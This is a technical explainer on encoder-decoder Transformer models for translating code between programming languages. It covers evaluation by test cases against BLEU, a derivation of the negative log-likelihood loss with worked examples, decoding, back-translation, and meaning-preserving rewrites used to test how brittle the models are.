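# Encoder-decoder models for code translation: the likelihood objective and how sensitivity to the form of the input is tested

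## What a code translation model does and what counts as correct

Code translation means turning a program in one programming language into a program in another that behaves the same way. Organisations need it when a language falls out of use or when old code has to run on new machines. Translating by hand is slow, and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia spent around $750 million and five years moving its platform from COBOL to Java. Since about 2020, researchers have trained neural networks to translate code. The standard design is the encoder-decoder Transformer, in which the encoder processes the given program and the decoder generates the new one. These models can translate a program correctly but fail on a rewritten version that behaves the same way.

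Older translators apply handwritten rules to a program's abstract syntax tree (AST), the tree that a parser builds from the program's text. Roziere, Lachaux and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages*, point out that somebody who knows both languages has to write the rules, and that each standard library function needs its own rule. Translating Python to Java also requires working out the types of variables that the Python programmer never declared. A neural model learns all of this from examples, without any guarantee of being correct.

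### One small function

The following Java function adds up an array after raising every element below `t` to `t`.

```java
static int sumRaised(int[] a, int t) {
    int s = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < a.length; i++) {
        if (a[i] > t) s += a[i]; else s += t;
    }
    return s;
}
```

For the array 3, 8, 5 and `t` = 4 it adds 4, 8 and 5 and returns 17. A correct Python translation looks like this:

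```python
def sum_raised(a, t):
    s = 0
    for i in range(len(a)):
        if a[i] > t:
            s += a[i]
        else:
            s += t
    return s
```

The Java function is the source program and the Python function is the target program. Together they make a parallel pair, which is one training example. The reference translation is the Python version that a dataset stores for a given source program. It is rarely the only correct translation. Here, the single line `return sum(max(x, t) for x in a)` would be equally correct.

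A model handles both programs as sequences of tokens, which are short pieces of text such as `if`, `(` or `+=`. The line inside the loop above is 21 tokens long, and a long name like `sumRaised` may be split into several tokens. Roziere and colleagues used a separate tokeniser for each language, so that extra spaces and blank lines are removed from Java, while Python's indentation is kept because it carries meaning. Training then adjusts the model to give a high probability to each token of the reference translation.

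### Why test cases decide

*Mutual-Supervised Learning for Sequential-to-Parallel Code Translation* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a translation *y* of a source program *x* as correct if *y(u)* = *x(u)* for every input *u* in *D(x)*, the set of valid inputs to *x*.

No algorithm can check this condition for every pair of programs, because Rice's theorem (1953) rules out a general procedure for deciding what programs compute. Particular pairs can sometimes be checked, and for the function above a short induction over the array comes close to a proof. It falls short because Java's `int` wraps round to negative numbers above 2,147,483,647, whereas Python's integers keep growing. Given the array `[2147483647, 1]` and `t` = 0, the Java function returns −2,147,483,648 and the Python function returns 2,147,483,648. The translation is correct only if *D(x)* excludes such inputs, an exclusion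 most programmers would probably accept.

Researchers therefore run the translation on a few inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. The usual score is Pass@1, the share of source programs whose single translation passes all its test cases. The score depends on which inputs are chosen. With the array 9, 8 and `t` = 4, a faulty translation that ignores `t` also returns 17. The error appears only when the array has an element below `t`.

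Because running code takes effort, many studies have instead compared the text of the output with a reference translation. BLEU measures how many short runs of tokens the two share, CodeBLEU adds matches in syntax and data flow, and exact match requires identical text. These metrics can score a wrong translation high or a correct one low. If a model swaps `s += a[i]` and `s += t` in the Python function, the output keeps every token of the reference but caps elements at `t` instead of raising smaller ones to `t`. The one-line version with `max` is correct but shares little text with the reference.

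Scoring translations by their similarity to a reference can greatly underrate or overrate them. Roziere and colleagues found that only 3.1% of their model's translations from C++ to Java matched the reference exactly, while 60.9% returned the expected outputs. Ke and colleagues translated C into CUDA, a language for graphics processors. GPT-4.1's CodeBLEU was less than half that of a small model they had trained for the task (36 against 82), but its Pass@1 was nearly as high (80% against 84%). *AVATAR* (Ahmad, Tushar and colleagues, 2021) reports the opposite error on whole programs. Its best model from Java to Python had a BLEU of 63, and 96.4% of its translations ran without an error, but only 6.8% computed the right answer.

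Test cases can also miss errors, because they cover only the inputs that somebody thought of. *Kaizen* (Ludwig, Anklesaria and colleagues, 2026) describes a translated simulation of neurons that was missing one line of the update step but still agreed with the original on three sets of inputs from the program's developers. Pass@1 is still by far the best of these measures, but it is an upper estimate of correctness.

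### The fine-tuned models

Parallel pairs are much scarcer than ordinary code, so developers usually train a translation model in two steps. They pre-train it on large amounts of code without translations, then fine-tune it on a few thousand parallel pairs for one language pair. The resulting model has roughly 100 to 400 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

Four of the models in the brittleness tests bring both a trained reader and a trained writer to the fine-tuning step:

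- CodeT5 comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *CodeT5*, who trained it to tell which tokens are identifiers, the names that programmers give to variables and functions, and to restore them when hidden.
- PLBART learned to repair damaged text. Ahmad, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *Unified Pre-training for Program Understanding and Generation*, took 470 million Java functions, 210 million Python functions and 47 million Stack Overflow posts, masked 35% of the tokens in each, and trained the model to produce the original.
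- UniXcoder, which Guo, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *UniXcoder*, introduced, is a single stack of layers. A mask that controls which tokens may look at which others makes it act as encoder and decoder together. Its pre-training included comments and syntax trees, but the trees lengthen the input by 70%, so at fine-tuning the model gets the program text alone.
- *NatGen* (2022) has the pre-training task closest to the subject of brittleness. The model receives code that a tool has made artificially awkward and has to recover the form in which developers wrote it.

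CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT are encoders only. *CodeBERT* (2020) used functions and their documentation in six languages for pre-training, and *GraphCodeBERT* (2020) added data flow, which tracks where each variable's value comes from. Neither model can write a program, so researchers attach a decoder. In *CodeXGLUE*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2021) used a six-layer decoder with randomly initialized weights. Guo and colleagues note that such a decoder gets no benefit from the pre-training and has to learn the target language from the parallel pairs alone.

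CodeGPT and CodeGen have only a decoder, which takes the source program and continues it with the translation. Lu and colleagues pre-trained CodeGPT to predict the next token of Python and Java functions. *CodeGen* (2022) is a family of models with up to 16.1 billion parameters, and the brittleness tests used a small one.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) list the sizes below for the models they tested in *Assessing and Improving Syntactic Adversarial Robustness of Pre-trained Models for Code Translation*.

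| Model | State at the start of fine-tuning | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | pre-trained encoder and decoder | 223 |
| NatGen | pre-trained encoder and decoder | 223 |
| PLBART | pre-trained encoder and decoder | 139 |
| UniXcoder | one pre-trained stack in both roles | 127 |
| CodeBERT | pre-trained encoder, new decoder | 173 |
| GraphCodeBERT | pre-trained encoder, new decoder | 173 |
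| CodeGPT | pre-trained decoder | 124 |
| CodeGen | pre-trained decoder | 355 |

CodeBERT has 125 million of the parameters, and the new decoder has the other 48 million. None of these models accepts long programs. PLBART cuts its input off at 512 tokens, and CodeT5's pre-training had the same limit according to *Dr. Boot* (2025), a study of program repair. Yang and colleagues set their limit at 350 tokens. These limits leave room for a single function but not for most source files.

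### The two datasets

Most of the tests draw on two collections of parallel pairs, and the two differ in ways that affect what a result means.

Lu and colleagues built the Java and C# pairs in CodeXGLUE from four open-source projects, Lucene, POI, JGit and Antlr, whose developers had written them in Java and later ported them to C#. They paired functions with the same signature in classes with the same or similar names, then removed duplicates, functions with empty bodies, and pairs whose shared tokens came to less than a third of their length. That left 11,800 pairs, with 10,300 for training, 500 for development and 1,000 for testing. The functions are short, averaging about 39 tokens in Java and 46 in C#. Java and C# look alike, and the overlap filter removed the least similar pairs, so a model can do well by copying most of its input and changing a few names. The benchmark has no test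 cases, and Lu and colleagues score it by exact match, BLEU and CodeBLEU, which can penalize a correct translation that differs from the reference.

AVATAR has Java and Python solutions to 9,515 programming problems. A little over half of the problems come from GeeksforGeeks, a website of programming articles and exercises, and most of the rest from contest sites. Ahmad, Tushar and colleagues kept up to five solutions per problem in each language and paired them in every combination, which gave 60,138 training pairs. The two programs in a pair solve the same problem, but the reference translation may use a different algorithm from the source program. Only 250 of the evaluation problems came with unit tests. Ahmad, Tushar and colleagues acknowledge that the collection focuses on data structures and algorithms and has few of the library calls common in commercial code.

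Yang and colleagues cleaned the AVATAR dataset for their brittleness tests. They kept single functions that compile, removed duplicates and functions that read from the keyboard, and ended with 2,600 pairs for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. Ten postgraduate students wrote five test cases for each test function and checked one another's work. With 200 test functions, each one accounts for half a percentage point of Pass@1, so small differences between models on this set deserve little weight.

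### Brittleness

Here is the Java function again, with a `while` loop in place of the `for` loop.

```java
static int sumRaised(int[] a, int t) {
    int s = 0;
    int i = 0;
    while (i < a.length) {
        if (a[i] > t) s += a[i]; else s += t;
        i++;
    }
    return s;
}
```

The `while` version returns the same value as the `for` version on every input. A change like this, which alters a program's text or structure but not its behaviour, is a meaning-preserving rewrite. A competent programmer would find the two versions about equally easy to translate. Suppose a model turns the `for` version into the correct Python above, but turns the `while` version into a Python `while` loop without the line `i += 1`. On a non-empty array, that program never stops, so it fails every test case that has one.

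Brittleness is the tendency of a model to fail on a meaning-preserving rewrite of a program that it translates correctly. A model that mistranslates both versions of a function is translating poorly, but the result is not evidence about its brittleness. The two translations can differ, as long as both are correct. For example, a Python `while` loop with its counter intact would be a correct translation of the second version.

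Real models fail in the same way as the invented example. Yang and colleagues show that CodeT5, translating from Java to Python, produced code with syntax errors after they replaced one kind of loop with the other. In a second case, they reversed a comparison, as in writing `t < a[i]` for `a[i] > t`, and the translation behaved incorrectly. According to Ludwig and colleagues, a translator that handles a program correctly should also handle all its equivalent variants correctly. Like equivalence itself, this can't be fully checked, because a program has infinitely many variants. Testers can only search for a variant that breaks the model, and failing to find one does not show that none exists.

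### Where these models stand in late 2026

CodeT5 and its relatives are now mostly research baselines. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) reviewed 149 papers on AI for code in *SoK* and date the change to 2023, when large language models replaced the smaller pre-trained Transformers. CodeT5 is still used in other systems. For example, *CodeT5-RNN* (2026) uses CodeT5's encoder, without the decoder, to produce representations of code.

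People increasingly use large language models for actual porting work. Some are general-purpose models that translate from an instruction without training on the benchmark's pairs, and others have had extra training for translation. Small models are still in use. In the C-to-CUDA tests of Ke and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached a Pass@1 of 85.6%. Qwen3, a decoder-only model with 0.6 billion parameters, reached 11.6% without further training and 84.4% after training on pairs that had passed automatically generated tests. Size seems to matter less than one might expect on a narrow task with well-checked data.

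Methods for checking translated code have lagged behind methods for producing it. In a July 2026 paper on scientific software, Ludwig and colleagues describe teams that rely on informal comparisons, project-specific scripts and a few unit tests. They propose differential testing, which runs the original and the translation on many generated inputs and flags any difference in their results.

Researchers still use the older models to study brittleness for practical reasons. Yang and colleagues ran their experiments on a machine with a consumer graphics card, and anyone who fine-tunes such a model knows exactly which parallel pairs they used. Nobody outside the developer can be sure what data a large language model was trained on. Ludwig and colleagues warn that the training data probably includes public benchmarks, so a high score may partly reflect memorization.

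## The encoder, the decoder and the negative log-likelihood objective

Fine-tuning raises the probabilities of the tokens in the reference translations by minimising a single number, the negative log-likelihood (NLL). Any ability a fine-tuned model has to handle a `while` loop comes from minimising the NLL or from pre-training.

### From source tokens to hidden states

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer to translate English into German and French. Models for code use the same design.

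The encoder first replaces each source token with a vector, a list of numbers adjusted during training. In the original model this list has 512 entries. The encoder then adds a second vector that depends on the token's position in the program, because the rest of the network ignores order. Without the position vector, shuffling the input tokens would only shuffle the output in the same way (Blondel and Roulet, 2024, *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*), so the encoder could not tell `a - b` from `b - a`.

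A stack of layers, six in the original, then mixes information between tokens. In each layer, the model multiplies every token's vector by learned matrices to get three new vectors, the query, the key and the value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of all the tokens by taking dot products, which are large when two vectors point in similar directions. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the token's new vector is the average of all the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values as the rows of *Q*, *K* and *V*, and *d* as the length of a key, the whole step is:

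```
Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d) V
```

Dividing by √*d* keeps the scores in a range where training works well. This step is called self-attention because the tokens of one program attend to each other. Each layer of the original model runs eight of these computations in parallel and then passes each token's result through a small feed-forward network.

The encoder outputs one vector per source token, the hidden states h₁, …, hₙ. In the Java function `sumRaised`, the hidden state for the `t` in `a[i] > t` can combine information from the declaration `int t`, the comparison and `s += t`, however far apart they are. Older encoder-decoder networks compressed the whole input into one vector, which KC and Morrison (2023) describe in *Neural Machine Translation for Code Generation* as a bottleneck for longer sequences.

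The hidden states depend on the program's text. The `while` version of `sumRaised` has different tokens in different positions, so it produces a different number of hidden states with different values. Nothing in the architecture makes the two sets equivalent for the decoder, so if they lead to equally good translations, that is a result of training.

### From hidden states to the next token

The decoder writes the target program one token at a time. Suppose it has produced the Python function as far as `if a[i]`, and the next token should be `>`. Each decoder layer begins with self-attention over the target tokens written so far, and a mask gives every later token a weight of zero. Next, cross-attention takes its queries from the decoder and its keys and values from the encoder's hidden states. The source program influences the translation only through cross-attention. To predict `>`, a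 well-trained model might put most of its cross-attention weight on the hidden states of Java's `a[i] > t`. A feed-forward network completes the layer.

The last layer yields a vector sₜ, the decoder state. Yang and colleagues write the final step as follows, where *W* and *b* are learned parameters:

```
P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) = softmax(W sₜ + b)
```

The multiplication gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The English-German system of Vaswani and colleagues had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. If `>` scores 6, `>=` scores 4, `<` scores 2 and everything else scores far lower, softmax turns the scores into probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

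The decoder starts from a special token and produces another to signal that the program is complete. The end token counts as part of the translation, so the model also has to learn when to stop.

CodeGPT and CodeGen have no encoder. They process the source program under the decoder's mask, so a source token's vector never depends on the source tokens after it. The discussion of the loss below also applies to them.

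### Deriving the loss

The model defines a probability for a whole target program *y* = y₁, …, y_T given a source program *x*. By the chain rule of probability, this is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it:

```
P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁, x)
```

The rule is exact and assumes nothing about programs. Training should make this product large for the reference translation. A product of several hundred numbers below 1 soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately, so the algorithm works with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The logarithm rises whenever its argument rises, so the same parameters maximise both. Reversing the sign gives a quantity to minimise:

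```
L(x, y) = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)
```

The training loss is the average of L(*x*, *y*) over all the parallel pairs. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss. With natural logarithms, a token at 0.99 adds 0.01, one at 0.5 adds 0.69 and one at 0.10 adds 2.30. The penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

After each batch of pairs, the algorithm computes how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss. This computation extends back through cross-attention to the encoder's parameters. Fine-tuning a Java-to-Python model therefore changes how the encoder represents Java, based on the probabilities the model assigns to Python tokens.

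The formula has no term for whether the output parses, compiles or runs. KC and Morrison note that a model trained to make the next token likely may produce syntactically incorrect tokens, and that some systems therefore let the decoder choose only tokens that the target language's grammar allows. Such a constraint would prevent the syntax errors that CodeT5 made after a change of loop, but not a wrong comparison.

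### Two models with almost the same loss

The loss is a sum over tokens, so it can be low even when one token has a low probability, provided the others have high ones. For example, two hypothetical models score the same reference translation of 20 tokens. Model A gives 19 of the tokens a probability of 0.99 and the remaining one 0.10, because it gives a wrong token 0.85 at that position. Model B gives all 20 tokens a probability of 0.88.

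| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from 19 tokens | 19 × 0.010 = 0.19 | 19 × 0.128 = 2.43 |
| Loss from the remaining token | 2.30 | 0.13 |
| Total loss | 2.49 | 2.56 |
| Probability of the whole reference | 8.3% | 7.8% |
| Output when the likeliest token always wins | wrong at one token | the reference translation |

Model A has the lower loss but produces the wrong program. Model B is less confident at every step, but it always ranks the reference token first, so its translation is correct. The loss depends on the probability assigned to the reference tokens, while the output depends on which token ranks highest at each step. Choosing the version of a model with the lowest loss on held-out pairs can therefore leave a developer with the worse translator.

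One odd word in twenty may do little harm in ordinary prose, but in a program the odd token can be a comparison operator that changes what the program does. Many tokens in a translated function, such as closing brackets and the second mention of a variable, are also easy to predict. They lower the average negative log-likelihood but give little information about how well the model predicts the tokens that determine the function's behaviour.

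### Teacher forcing

To compute P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, *x*) during training, the decoder receives the true previous tokens from the reference translation, even if it would have predicted different ones. This is called teacher forcing. Blondel and Roulet point out that it makes Transformer training highly parallel. All the true tokens are available from the start, so the model can compute all 20 probabilities in one pass, while the mask hides later tokens from each position.

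When the trained model translates a new program, it has no reference translation, so it predicts each token from its own earlier output. Model A's probabilities of 0.99 apply only when the preceding tokens are correct. After it writes its wrong token, every later prediction depends on text that may be unlike anything in the training data.

The mismatch can turn a harmless choice into an error. Suppose a model opens the loop in the running example with `for x in a:` where the reference has `for i in range(len(a)):`. This is good Python, and the next line should be `if x > t:`. But if the training pairs nearly always use an index, the model may continue with `if a[i] > t:`, and the program crashes because `i` is undefined.

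One remedy from natural-language translation is scheduled sampling, which replaces some of the true previous tokens with the model's own predictions, more often as training proceeds. Takase and Kiyono (2021), in *Rethinking Perturbations in Encoder-Decoders for Fast Training*, tested it on English-to-German translation and found little benefit. For the smaller of two Transformers, the average BLEU was 26.54 with scheduled sampling and 26.59 without it, and training ran 12% slower. For the larger one, it was 26.99 with scheduled sampling and 26.88 without it. Replacing random tokens on both the input and the output side worked better for the larger model, with a BLEU of 27.57, and took no extra time.

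Neither method carries over easily to code. Scheduled sampling changes the decoder's input but keeps the reference as the target. If the model's guess `x` replaces `i` in the loop header, the target two lines later is still `a[i]`, so the model is trained to use a variable that the program never defined. Random replacement on the input side usually changes what the source program does or stops it from compiling.

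### Choosing the output

The simplest way to generate a program is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, but it doesn't always find the most probable program. Suppose that after the line `def sum_raised(a, t):` the model gives `s` a probability of 0.6 and `return` a probability of 0.4. After `s`, the most probable way to finish the program has a probability of only 0.5, because the model spreads its probability over several kinds of loop. After `return`, the one-line version with `max` follows with a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with `s` and ends with a program whose probability is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, while the one-line version has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

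Exhaustive search would compare all possible outputs, but with a vocabulary of 37,000 tokens there are more than 10⁹¹ sequences of length 20. Beam search is the usual compromise. At each step it extends a fixed number of partial programs by one token and keeps the most probable results. If a beam of two keeps both openings, the search finds the one-line version. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the beam size as a trade-off between accuracy and the amount of computation.

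Beam search looks for programs to which the model assigns high probability, and it can't correct those probabilities. If model A assigns a probability of 0.99 to each token after its wrong one, the wrong program has a probability of about 0.70 and the reference 0.08, so a wider beam still selects the wrong program. Beam search can also return several candidates, but only one translation counts toward Pass@1.

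Label smoothing changes the loss to discourage extreme confidence. In the version that Vaswani and colleagues used, the target at each step gives about 0.9 to the reference token and spreads the remaining 0.1 over the vocabulary. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives the reference token a probability of about 0.9, and it rises as that probability approaches 1. *Towards better decoding and language model integration in sequence to sequence models* (2016), a paper on speech recognition, explains that smoothing makes predictions less concentrated and keeps the softmax away from the extremes, where little gradient reaches the lower layers. However, smoothing spreads the extra probability regardless of meaning. In place of `>` in the running example, `>=` and `import` get the same tiny share, although `>=` gives a correct program and `import` gives a syntax error. The loss that Yang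 and colleagues give for code translation has no smoothing.

### Harmless and harmful departures

A model translating `sumRaised` might write `if a[i] >= t:` where the reference translation has `if a[i] > t:`. The two conditions differ only when `a[i]` equals `t`, and then adding `a[i]` is the same as adding `t`, so the function returns the same result on every input.

In the second, it writes `range(len(a) - 1)` where the reference has `range(len(a))`, so the loop stops one element early. For the array 3, 8, 5 and `t` = 4, the function returns 12 instead of 17.

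Under teacher forcing, each departure is a difference at one token. In the first case the reference has `>` and the model favours `>=`, and in the second the reference has a closing bracket and the model favours a minus sign. If the model gives the reference token a probability of 0.4 and the other token 0.6, either case adds 0.92 to the loss. The formula contains only the probability of the reference token, so the loss can't depend on what the other token would do when the program runs. Training therefore penalises a harmless variant as much as a bug when the reference token has the same probability in both cases.

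Real translation models make errors that involve just as little text. *Code Translation with Compiler Representations* (Szafraniec, Rozière and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from TransCoder, Rozière and colleagues' model. When TransCoder translated a C++ function into Rust, it replaced a signed integer type with an unsigned one, so the translation can't accept negative numbers. In a Go translation of a Java test for divisibility by 9, it wrote `>` where the program needed `>>`, a bit-shift operator.

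Training on test results would distinguish between the two departures. KC and Morrison describe methods in which the model generates a whole program, a computer runs the tests, and the outcome becomes a reward. The loss is minus the expected reward. The algorithm can't differentiate a test result, because it doesn't change smoothly with the parameters. Instead, it estimates the direction of improvement by weighting the log-probability of each generated program by its reward. The version with `>=` would get full reward, and the shortened loop would lose it as soon as a test case ran. However, the model has to generate programs, and somebody has to supply tests, throughout training.

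### The reference as a sample of one

The NLL also has a statistical reading, which shows what the best possible model would do. Suppose that programmers who translate a source program *x* produce the translation *y* with a probability P_data(*y* | *x*). The expected loss on *x* is then the average of −log P(*y* | *x*) under that distribution. Adding and subtracting log P_data(*y* | *x*) splits it into two parts:

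```
expected loss on x = − Σ_y P_data(y | x) log P(y | x)

                   = − Σ_y P_data(y | x) log P_data(y | x)
                     + Σ_y P_data(y | x) log [ P_data(y | x) / P(y | x) ]
```

The first part is the entropy of the programmers' choices, which no parameter of the model can change. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the data's distribution to the model's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. Averaging over the source programs in the data therefore gives

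```
expected loss = average over x of [ entropy + KL( P_data(· | x) ‖ P(· | x) ) ]
```

so minimising the expected NLL is the same as minimising the KL divergence between the data's P(*y* | *x*) and the model's, averaged over the training inputs. Blondel and Roulet derive the corresponding result for distributions without an input.

If 70% of programmers would write the loop version of `sum_raised` and 30% the one-line version, the best model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and its expected loss is 0.61. But a dataset usually stores one translation for each source program. If it stores only the loop version, the loss on that pair reaches its minimum of zero when the model gives that version a probability of 1, so training pushes the model to put all of its probability on one programmer's choice.

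The problem is common. In AVATAR, 82.5% of the data have only one reference translation according to Xie, Naik and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentation for Code Translation with Comparable Corpora and Multiple References*. They had CodeT5 write the missing alternatives itself:

1. They fine-tuned CodeT5 on the original parallel pairs and generated many candidate translations of each source program.
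2. They made up random inputs of the right types, ran the source program on them, and discarded inputs that caused an error.
3. They kept only the candidates whose outputs matched the source program's on all the remaining inputs.
4. From these they chose the ones that differed most in their text, so that a change from `i++` to `i += 1` would not count for much, and added them as further references.

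With the extra references, the share of test functions that CodeT5 translated correctly rose from 61.0% to 68.1% from Java to Python, and from 52.0% to 61.6% from Python to Java. When only 100 parallel pairs were available, the Java-to-Python share rose from 6.5% to 26.9%. Xie and colleagues also combined the method with a first round of training on pairs of programs that had similar purposes but not necessarily the same structure. The combined model produced at least 16 different correct translations among 20 candidates for 214 Java functions, compared with 145 for CodeT5 with ordinary fine-tuning.

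Adding more references did not always improve the result. Xie and colleagues suspect that some source programs gain many new references and others few, which unbalances the training data. Random inputs can also let a faulty candidate through, and training then treats it as a correct reference.

A reference translation can contain information that the source program lacks. In an example from *Exploring Data Augmentation for Code Generation Tasks* (Chen and Lampouras, 2023), a C# method returns `escherRecords[index]` and the Java reference returns `escherRecords.get(index)`. The right Java form depends on whether `escherRecords` is an array or a list, which the method alone doesn't reveal. A model that kept the square brackets got no credit under exact match. It could only have learned to prefer `get` from the habits of Java programmers.

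### What the loss leaves open

The KL formula averages only over the source programs in the training data, so it doesn't measure the model's behaviour on any other program. Let *r(x)* be a meaning-preserving rewrite of a training program *x*, such as the `while` version of `sumRaised`. Unless *r(x)* is also in the training data, no term contains P(*y* | *r(x)*), and no term compares the output for *x* with the output for *r(x)*. A model that translates the `for` version perfectly but returns an empty function for the `while` version can therefore have the same training loss as a model that handles both.

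Any supervised method has this gap, since training data are finite. Code translation is unusual in that a correct output for an input outside the data is often already known. Because *x* and *r(x)* behave identically, every correct translation of one is a correct translation of the other. For example, the reference for the `for` version is also correct for the `while` version. Standard fine-tuning does not use this fact, but some later methods do, by adding rewritten programs to the training data or another term to the loss.

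Generalisation may still close much of the gap. A model uses the same parameters for every program, so if other training pairs contain `while` loops, what it learned there can carry over to `sumRaised`. Pre-training on hundreds of millions of functions exposes it to many ways of writing the same thing, and NatGen goes further by practising on awkward code. The model of Roziere and colleagues can't be brittle to extra spaces in Java, because the tokeniser discards them before they reach the model.

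Generalisation may also be uneven, because reference translations tend to mirror the structure of their source programs. Even in a collection of independently written solutions, Xie and colleagues found that for 83.41% of the Java programs with an `if` statement, the corresponding Python program had one too. A model can therefore lower its loss considerably by learning which constructs usually correspond. Java's counting loop becomes `for i in range(…)` so regularly that a model can produce it without tracking the counter. To translate a `while` loop, the model must carry over the starting value, the condition and the increment, which may be several lines apart. If the training data contain few such loops, the model gets little practice in translating them.

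Yang and colleagues describe a robust translator as one that captures the meaning of the source code without overfitting its syntax. Minimising the NLL favours the use of either meaning or syntax if it helps to predict the reference tokens.

### Training when parallel pairs are scarce

TransCoder learned to translate between C++, Java and Python without parallel pairs. Roziere and colleagues trained it with the loss derived above but changed what serves as the source and the target. Their training has three parts.

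The first is masked language modelling, in which the encoder fills in masked tokens. All the languages share one encoder, and tokens such as `for`, `if`, digits and operators occur in all of them, so similar code in different languages ends up with similar hidden states. The second is denoising, in which the model receives a function with tokens masked, removed or shuffled and has to write the original. The decoder's first token names the output language, so the same model can translate a Python function by encoding it and starting to decode with the token for C++.

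The third part is back-translation. The model translates a real Python function *y* into Java, which gives a possibly faulty program x̂. It then trains on the pair (x̂, *y*) as if x̂ were a human-written source program. With the input first and the target second, the last two objectives are:

```
denoising:         L(noise(y), y)
back-translation:  L(x̂, y),  where x̂ is the model's own translation of y
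```

The target is always code that a person wrote, so the decoder trains on real programs and the errors appear only in the input. As the model gets better at translating Python to Java, it produces better training pairs for Java to Python, and vice versa. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, TransCoder translated 49.1% of Java functions into correct Python, while CodeT5 fine-tuned on parallel pairs translated 61.0%.

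A faulty x̂ pairs a program with a translation that behaves differently. To avoid this, *Leveraging Automated Unit Tests for Unsupervised Code Translation* (2021) runs unit tests on the model's translations and uses only those that pass to form new parallel pairs. The share of correct translations rose by 12.6 percentage points on average, with the largest gain, 24 points, for Python to C++.

Back-translation also helps when some parallel pairs exist. Chen and Lampouras trained a Java-to-C# model on the CodeXGLUE pairs and used it to translate 377,000 lines of extra Java into C#. They then trained a C#-to-Java model on the result and fine-tuned it on the original pairs. With CodeBERT as the encoder, exact matches rose from 57.4% to 61.4%. The model also carried over Java conventions, writing `get` in the `escherRecords` example. Since CodeXGLUE has no test cases, it is unclear how much of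 the gain comes from better code and how much from closer imitation of the references.

Back-translation widens the range of source programs on which the loss is computed, because x̂ is often written in a form that no programmer chose. But it isn't designed to give the model several versions of the same program, and the model's translations tend to repeat the same patterns.

Szafraniec and colleagues came closer to tying equivalent programs together. Their model, TransCoder-IR, adds the intermediate representation (IR) that a compiler produces on the way from source code to machine code. They used LLVM, a compiler toolkit whose IR looks much the same whichever language the program came from. Where *z* is the IR of a function *x*, and the plus sign joins two texts end to end, two of the three new objectives use the same NLL:

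```
IR generation:             L(x, z)
translation auto-encoding: L(noise(x) + noise(z), x + z)
```

The other new objective trains the encoder to fill in hidden tokens in a function and its IR together. Training alternates between these three objectives and TransCoder's original three. At translation time the model needs only the source program.

In IR generation, unlike the other objectives, programs with different texts can have the same target. The compiler computes constant sums in advance, so a function that returns 26 + 16 and one that returns 39 + 3 get the same IR. An optimising compiler will often also reduce a `for` loop and the matching `while` loop to the same IR. For the model to predict that IR from either version, the encoder has to represent what the two have in common, and Szafraniec and colleagues designed the objective to encourage this.

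On average across translations between C++, Go, Java and Rust, 39.8% of TransCoder's translations were correct, compared with 44.2% when all three new objectives were added. Translating from the IR alone reached only 16.4%, partly because the compilers for different languages produce slightly different IR. The method also needs code that compiles by itself, and most functions taken from larger projects don't. Szafraniec and colleagues obtained IR for 344,400 of 6.6 million C++ functions and 19,200 of 576,300 Rust functions. They measured correctness on functions as programmers had written them, so the effect of a shared IR on brittleness is plausible but untested.

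## Rewriting a program without changing what it does

A test for brittleness compares a model's translation of a program with its translation of a meaning-preserving rewrite. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, which checks how two outputs relate when the correct output is hard to establish. In *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025) give the example of a program that computes sines. A tester who doesn't know the sine of *x* can still check that the program returns the same value for *x* and for π − *x*. In code translation, the test cases for the original program also apply to the translation of the rewritten one, if the rewrite preserves behaviour.

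### From syntax tree to new text

Editing a program as plain text is risky. A search-and-replace on `+=`, for example, would also change any string or comment that contains those characters. Yang and colleagues therefore work on the AST in CoTR, their tool for testing and improving translation models. CoTR parses programs with tree-sitter, a toolkit with parsers for many languages. Rewriting the statement `s += t;` in the running example takes five steps:

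1. The parser turns the function into a tree, in which the statement is an assignment node with three parts: `s`, `+=` and `t`.
2. The tool looks for nodes that match a rule. Here the rule is to write out shorthand assignments in full, and this node matches because of its operator.
3. The tool replaces the node with one that has the operator `=` and an addition on its right-hand side.
4. It prints the changed tree as text, which gives `s = s + t;`.
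5. It runs the new function on the test cases.

In a compact notation, the third step is:

```
before:  assign(s, +=, t)
after:   assign(s, =, add(s, t))
```

The tree also records how expressions group. For `s *= x + y`, the new right-hand side multiplies `s` by the whole sum, so the tool has to print `s = s * (x + y)`. Pasting the text together would give `s * x + y`, which can have a different value.

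Yang and colleagues require the rewritten program to pass every test case that the original passes and to be as informative and readable as the original. Passing the tests doesn't prove that the two versions agree on every input, but it does keep the score fair. If a rewrite changes the function's behaviour only on inputs that the five test cases miss, a faithful translation of the rewritten function still passes all five, so the model doesn't lose credit for a fault in the rewrite.

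A rewrite must preserve everything a caller can observe, such as printed output or changes to an array that the caller passed in. The test cases must also match the rewritten program. If a rewrite renames `sumRaised` to `f`, a correct Python translation will define `f` and fail a test that calls `sum_raised`.

### Four families

Asgari and colleagues found 121 different rewrites in 45 papers on testing neural models of code. Most belong to four families, and each family removes or changes a different kind of clue.

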